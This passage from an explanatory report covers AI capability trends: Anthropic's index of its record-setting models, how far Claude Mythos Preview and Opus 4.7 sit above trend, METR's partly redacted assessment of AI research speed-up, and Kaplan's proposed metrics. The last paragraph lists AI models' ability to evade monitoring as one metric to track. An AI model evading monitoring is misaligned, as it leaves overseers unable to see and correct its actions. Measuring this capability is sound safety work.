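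Anthropic fits a line through its own record-setting models and compares the slopes before and after a possible break. The eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6 improved by about 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, about as far ahead of trend as the November models seem to be on the ECI. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the line, within the usual error. It scored below Mythos Preview, so it set no record and is not part of the slope comparison.

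One high score can't determine a new slope, because the slope also depends on when the new trend began. If the trend changed two months before Mythos Preview, the pace rose 3.6-fold. If it changed six months before, the increase was 1.9-fold, and if twelve months before, 1.4-fold. Opus 4.7 scored near the old trend line, but this is only weak evidence against a general speed-up, because companies also release models that are smaller than their best.

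A company can score its models before release, so its index need not wait for launch dates, but outsiders can't check that index. METR had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that most of the METR staff involved thought a roughly twofold speed-up on well-specified tasks was likely. METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

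Kaplan, too, wants to track more than a capability trend. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan proposes tracking loss, overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last could give the earliest warning, because faster research raises benchmark scores only after it has produced a better model.
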